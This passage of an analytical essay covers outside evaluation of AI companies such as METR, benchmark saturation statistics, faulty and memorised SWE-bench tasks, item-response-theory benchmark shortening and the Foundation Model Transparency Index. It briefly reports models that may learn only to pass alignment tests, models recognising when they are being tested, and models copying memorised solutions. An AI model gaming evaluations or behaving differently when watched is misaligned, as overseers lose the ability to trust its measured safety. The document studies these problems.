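METR's independence is less clear-cut. It has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once in 2026, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic could end the arrangement if the findings became too uncomfortable, and METR's staff know it. A company can't opt out of a required financial audit, and the PCAOB inspects the auditors, while no comparable body inspects METR.

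Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy took a small step in this direction by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Managers therefore no longer have the only say in who reviews their work, though the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR, questions whether auditing is the right model. She argues that AI companies' claims about safety are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. She would rather have outsiders investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the risks, looking for evidence and publishing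 as much of it as possible. Published evidence would let companies copy one another's methods, bring in scientists who don't profit from speed, and let everybody judge whether the evaluators are any good.

This is a strong answer to Gyges, because readers who can see the evidence don't need to trust the evaluator as much. METR came fairly close in August with its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, publishing a description of its methods but not its prompts or code. The November assessment fell well short because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR did list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they have to trust METR.

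Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk under review. A government body with access to the full evidence could check METR's reasoning without disclosing anything to competitors. Rival companies and outside scientists, whom Cotra also lists as beneficiaries, would still not see that evidence.

An auditor checks whether a company followed a rule, such as running a test every three months. When the company has written an argument instead, an investigator is more useful. Anthropic's rewrite therefore made outside investigation more valuable and left auditors fewer rules to check. A company could use both rules and arguments, for example by publishing risk reports and also promising never to run an unmonitored agent with access to sensitive systems.

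Outsiders can also put the same questions to several companies, which no company's own framework does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally over the same four weeks. Ratings from one assessor applying one standard are easier to compare than ratings that each company defines for itself.

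None of these arrangements yet measures detection power. To measure it, a company could have one team secretly train models with hidden faults and ask the evaluators to pick them out from sound ones. Evaluators who found all ten of ten planted faults might still miss as many as a quarter of such faults in general, because evaluators with that miss rate would find all ten about one time in 18. Faults that arise by accident may also be harder to find than planted ones.

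## AI benchmarks and transparency scorecards

AI benchmarks are prone to ceiling effects because their tasks stay the same while the models improve. Benchmark makers respond by writing harder tests. Researchers who pay to run the tests look for ways to shorten them.

### When the best models tie

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies 60 text-based benchmarks. It calls a benchmark *saturated* if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are close together but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only *stagnated*, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

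Whether two scores are too close depends on sampling error. The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of all the tasks its makers could have written, and another sample would give slightly different scores. A score s on n tasks has a standard error of √(s × (1 − s) / n). Suppose model A solves 405 of 500 tasks (81%) and model B solves 395 (79%):

- Standard error for A: √(0.81 × 0.19 / 500) = 1.8 percentage points
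- Standard error for B: √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500) = 1.8 points
- Standard error of the difference: √(1.8² + 1.8²) = 2.5 points

The two-point gap is smaller than its standard error. It would be significant at the usual 95% level only if it were about five points or if the benchmark had about 3,100 tasks.

This calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it ignores that both models attempt the same tasks. If A solves 20 tasks that B fails, and B solves 10 that A fails, the standard error of the difference is only 1.1 points and the gap is almost significant. A reader with only the two totals can't calculate this, and researchers often don't. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

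Akhtar and colleagues turn the same idea into a saturation index:

1. Subtract the fifth-best score on the benchmark from the best.
2. Calculate the standard error of that gap, but with √n in place of n as the number of tasks.
3. Divide the gap by its standard error to get R.
4. The index is e^(−R²).

The index is 1 if the top five models tie, and approaches 0 as their scores move apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if the index is at least 0.7, and very high if it is at least 0.9. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high.

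The figure of 29 depends heavily on step 2. Akhtar and colleagues used √n so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results, but this treats a benchmark with 500 tasks as if it had 22. If the best model scores 81% and the fifth-best 76%, the index is 0.85 (high), whereas using the actual number of tasks would make it 0.02 (low). When the researchers tried this alternative on all 60 benchmarks, the ranking by saturation hardly changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

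The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) estimates ceilings by fitting growth curves to the best scores over time. The estimates are 94% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. If these estimates are right, a model that scores 90% can gain only four more percentage points on MMLU and two on GPQA Diamond, rather than ten. But each curve is fitted to only seven or eight data points, and the same method gives an impossible ceiling of 104% for HumanEval, a programming test.

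Saturation isn't necessarily a defect. If a benchmark is a valid test of some skill, a tie near the top means that the best models have mastered that skill. The benchmark can still identify a new model that does badly. Similarly, the measures of hospital accreditors that CMS retired because nearly everyone scored well could still have identified a poor performer.

### What protected a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues compared benchmarks with different designs to find out which features delay saturation:

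| Feature | Benchmarks with and without it | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Private test questions | 4 and 56 | No clear difference |
| Open-ended answers | 31 and 28 | No clear difference |
| Tasks not generated from a template | 46 and 14 | No significant difference |
| Several languages | 16 and 44 | Lower, but these benchmarks were 16 months younger on average |
| Selection of tasks by experts | Not stated | Lower at a similar age |
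| More tasks | Not applicable | Lower |

The result for private questions is surprising, since hiding the questions should keep models from training on them. But the sample included only four private benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The benefit of more tasks partly comes from how the index is calculated. If a benchmark had 50,000 tasks instead of 500 and the scores were still 81% and 76%, its index would fall from 0.85 to 0.19. More tasks do allow small differences to be measured more precisely, but a lower index doesn't show that a long benchmark stays difficult for longer.

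Expert selection is more promising because the number of experts doesn't enter the formula, though the researchers caution that age may still explain some of the difference. Many benchmarks evidently lose resolution soon after release, since 43% of those released in the past two years were already saturated. The share was only somewhat higher, about 55%, among benchmarks more than five years old, and the trend with age wasn't statistically significant.

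### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix software bugs. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads the report and changes the code. Its changes must pass hidden tests that the original code failed, as well as tests that check whether everything else still works.

SWE-bench Verified is a shortened version of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark in which many tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests. To create it, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks in 2024 and kept 500. The research group Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of those 500 tasks still had errors.

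In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame, engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

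- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One task described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

At least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were therefore faulty. Faulty tasks matter little while models are weak, but they come to dominate the results as models improve. Suppose no model can pass those 82 tasks. They would make up 27% of the failures of a model that fails 300 tasks, but 82% of the failures of one that fails only 100, so the stronger model's score would be a poor measure of what it still can't do.

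Some models passed faulty tasks because they had seen the answers in training. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Memorization may not explain the whole rise, since earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks.

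OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task. Google's model did so for one task when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers during the questioning, so its questions could have revealed some of them, but OpenAI used another model to check for this in the cases with the strongest evidence.

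OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it has an interest in how people regard the scores. But its own models were among those it exposed, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The audit may have understated the problem. It covered only tasks that o3 found difficult, so it would have missed any tests for the other 362 tasks that accepted wrong solutions.

Scores can also change when the tasks and the model stay the same. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software that lets models read files and run commands during the test, and scores improved significantly. A test can also reveal less if the model recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding of internal signs of such recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

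OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, written the day after OpenAI first recommended the test, reported that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

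If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach the 80.3% pass rate. Some broken tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. The rapid rise in scores therefore reflects both real progress and faults in the test. OpenAI uses such scores when it assigns risk levels to its models.

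### Shortening a benchmark with data about its items

Large benchmarks are expensive to run. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of more than $10,000 to test one model on HELM, a collection of benchmarks, and developers often test the same model many times during training. Polo and colleagues shortened several benchmarks using *item response theory*, a set of statistical methods that exam boards developed for tests such as the SAT.

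The theory assigns each model an ability θ. Each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates models just below that difficulty from models just above it. In the simplest version with both properties, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. These are the chances for two items that both have a difficulty of 1:

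| Model's ability | Item with discrimination 2 | Item with discrimination 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

A correct answer to the item with discrimination 2 is strong evidence that the model's ability is closer to 2 than to 0, while a correct answer to the other item is weak evidence of this. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) applies such methods to an AI agent that its developers keep updating. It also describes the simpler Rasch model, in which every item has the same discrimination.

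Researchers estimate these values from a table of which earlier models answered which items correctly, choosing the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the table most probable. An item that most models fail gets a high difficulty. An item that strong models pass and weak ones fail gets a high discrimination. When strong models fail an item as often as weak ones, its discrimination is low and its answer key may be wrong.

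Polo and colleagues then select the items as follows:

1. They sort the items into 100 clusters with similar estimated values.
2. They keep the item closest to the centre of each cluster.
3. They weight each item by the size of its cluster. If a cluster contains 280 of a benchmark's 14,000 items, the item that represents it counts for 2% of the score.

They can improve the result by estimating a new model's ability from its answers and using the formula to predict how it would have done on the items it wasn't given. Clustering also makes the deleted items more likely to resemble the remaining ones, as the Spearman–Brown formula assumes.

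The best version of the method used 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items to predict the full scores of newly released models to within 1.9 percentage points on average. Much of this accuracy comes from ordinary sampling, because a score's precision depends on how many items a model answers and hardly at all on how many it skips. For a model that scores 70%, 100 random items would give an average error of about 3.7 points, and about 370 would match the 1.9 points. Item response theory therefore reduces the required number from about 370 to 100. Anyone who needs only a rough total can get the rest of the reduction, from 14,000 to about 370, by drawing items at random.

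An error of two points is acceptable for following a model's progress during training, but not for ranking two models that are one point apart. The short version can also miss a weakness in a single subject, such as law, because MMLU covers 57 subjects and 100 items include fewer than two per subject on average.

### Why the selection can fail for stronger models

An item reveals most about a model that has an even chance of getting it right. In item response theory, the information from one item is a² × p × (1 − p), and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Suppose a short benchmark has 100 items, all with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, which suited the models available when researchers chose them:

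| Model's ability | Expected score | Total information | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 98% | 7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 1 | 1.0 |

For a model with an ability of 4, these 100 items provide as much information as a single item does for a model with an ability of 1. A real short benchmark has a range of difficulties, so it loses information more slowly. But the hardest items, which may be the only ones that can separate the next generation of models, are also the ones researchers know least about. If every earlier model failed an item, researchers can tell that it is hard, but not how hard or how well it discriminates.

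New models may also get different items wrong. Polo and colleagues warn that patterns of right and wrong answers can change over time, which is why they prefer item response theory to clustering the answers directly. *Anchor Points* (2023), an earlier study that also used a few items to represent many, found that patterns learned from one group of models didn't carry over well to all others, though using models from several families helped. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts a model's scores on some benchmarks from its scores on others, the error varied about 40-fold among 84 models. A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for an unusual model.

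*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) casts doubt on whether item response theory is worth the effort. It tests whether the most informative items rank models in the same order as the full benchmark, and finds that they don't reliably beat random items at any length. This doesn't directly contradict Polo and colleagues, who chose items to represent the whole benchmark and tried to reproduce scores rather than rankings. But anyone who shortens a benchmark should compare the result with a random sample of the same size.

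The difficulty estimates also appear to be stable. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics items from the answers of 35 models, and the order of difficulty barely changed when it added five more models. However, an item can keep the same difficulty and still become too easy to be useful.

One remedy is to choose new items as models improve. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that high discrimination helps most when an item's difficulty is close to the model's ability, so the best items for one model may be poor for the next. Another remedy is to rely less on earlier models when choosing items. *Scales++* (2025) chooses them by the mental skills they require. Using 2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, it predicted full scores with an average error of 2.9 points.

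This kind of shortening fits the learning explanation better than any other considered so far. Researchers choose the items using performance data, and nobody needs to lobby for a cut. Anyone who doubts the short version can run the full benchmark and measure what was lost. Hospital accreditors and defence contractors can't do this as cheaply, because giving an organisation the longer test means sending inspectors back.

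### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power, risks and use. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn points by reporting that its model is dangerous.

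| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Original 100 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | Same 100 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | Revised 100 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 occurred both because companies disclosed more and because the researchers began asking them for reports instead of relying on public information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records that 14 of the 19 companies contacted sent reports, which made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Some of this information was modest, such as a statement that a company hadn't used human labour to create training data.

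At an average of 58, the index was far from a ceiling effect. The researchers revised the indicators anyway, because AI had changed and they wanted disclosures to be more useful. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the web page of the Stanford centre that runs the index, describes this as raising the bar. The number of indicators stayed at 100, which hides how much Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, merged, split and replaced:

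| Subject | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risks, limitations and trustworthiness | Merged into one group of five indicators |
| Sources of training data | One indicator split into two, on languages and subject areas |
| Monitoring after release | New group of seven indicators |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | New indicator |
| Enforcement of usage rules | Indicators on justification and appeals replaced by ones on frequency and regional differences |

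The last change added to the index but also removed information about whether a company explains its decision to block a user or lets the user appeal.

The harder indicators spread companies' scores out. The gap between the best company and the average was 17 points in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. Three companies, led by IBM, averaged 78, seven averaged 36 and three averaged 15. Resolution remains lower among the largest developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle group, so their totals are less informative than their answers to individual indicators. For instance, Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, plus others that OpenAI did not.

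None of the 13 companies satisfied the new indicator on overlap between training data and test questions. The indicator therefore doesn't affect the ranking, and a routine pruning rule might delete it. But it shows that no company adequately discloses whether its models were trained on the test answers, the problem that undermined SWE-bench Verified.

### Comparing scores across a revision

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) promised both to track whether companies became more transparent and to adjust the indicators as the industry changed. These aims conflict because, once the indicators change, a lower score may mean only that the new ones are harder to satisfy.

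Wan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that transparency has worsened after earlier progress. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), is more cautious in its text than in its title and includes a reminder to keep the change of criteria in mind.

The choice of companies explains about half of the fall. Four companies were new in 2025, and all scored below average: DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average for the other nine was

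(13 × 40.69 − 32 − 26 − 14 − 14) / 9 = 49

That is nine points below the 2024 average, compared with 17 for the full group. Even this comparison isn't exact, because some companies in the 2024 average were no longer in the index.

Missing reports explain some of the remaining nine points. Only 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to send a report, down from 74%. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had sent reports in 2024. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, partly because they can disclose information that outsiders can't find. The harder questions may have discouraged some companies from taking part, which would have weakened the evidence behind the scores.

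Some of the decline in scores reflects reduced disclosure. In 2024 the developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Under the same new indicators, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral lost 37 points, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six. Harder questions alone are unlikely to explain such different results, although Mistral's missing report may account for part of its fall.

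Exam boards deal with this problem by repeating some old questions in each new test, so they can compare two groups on the same items. The researchers could do something similar, because the nine indicators on computing power are largely the same as before. A separate score covering only the indicators that haven't changed since 2023, for the six companies in all three editions, would show how much less those companies now disclose.
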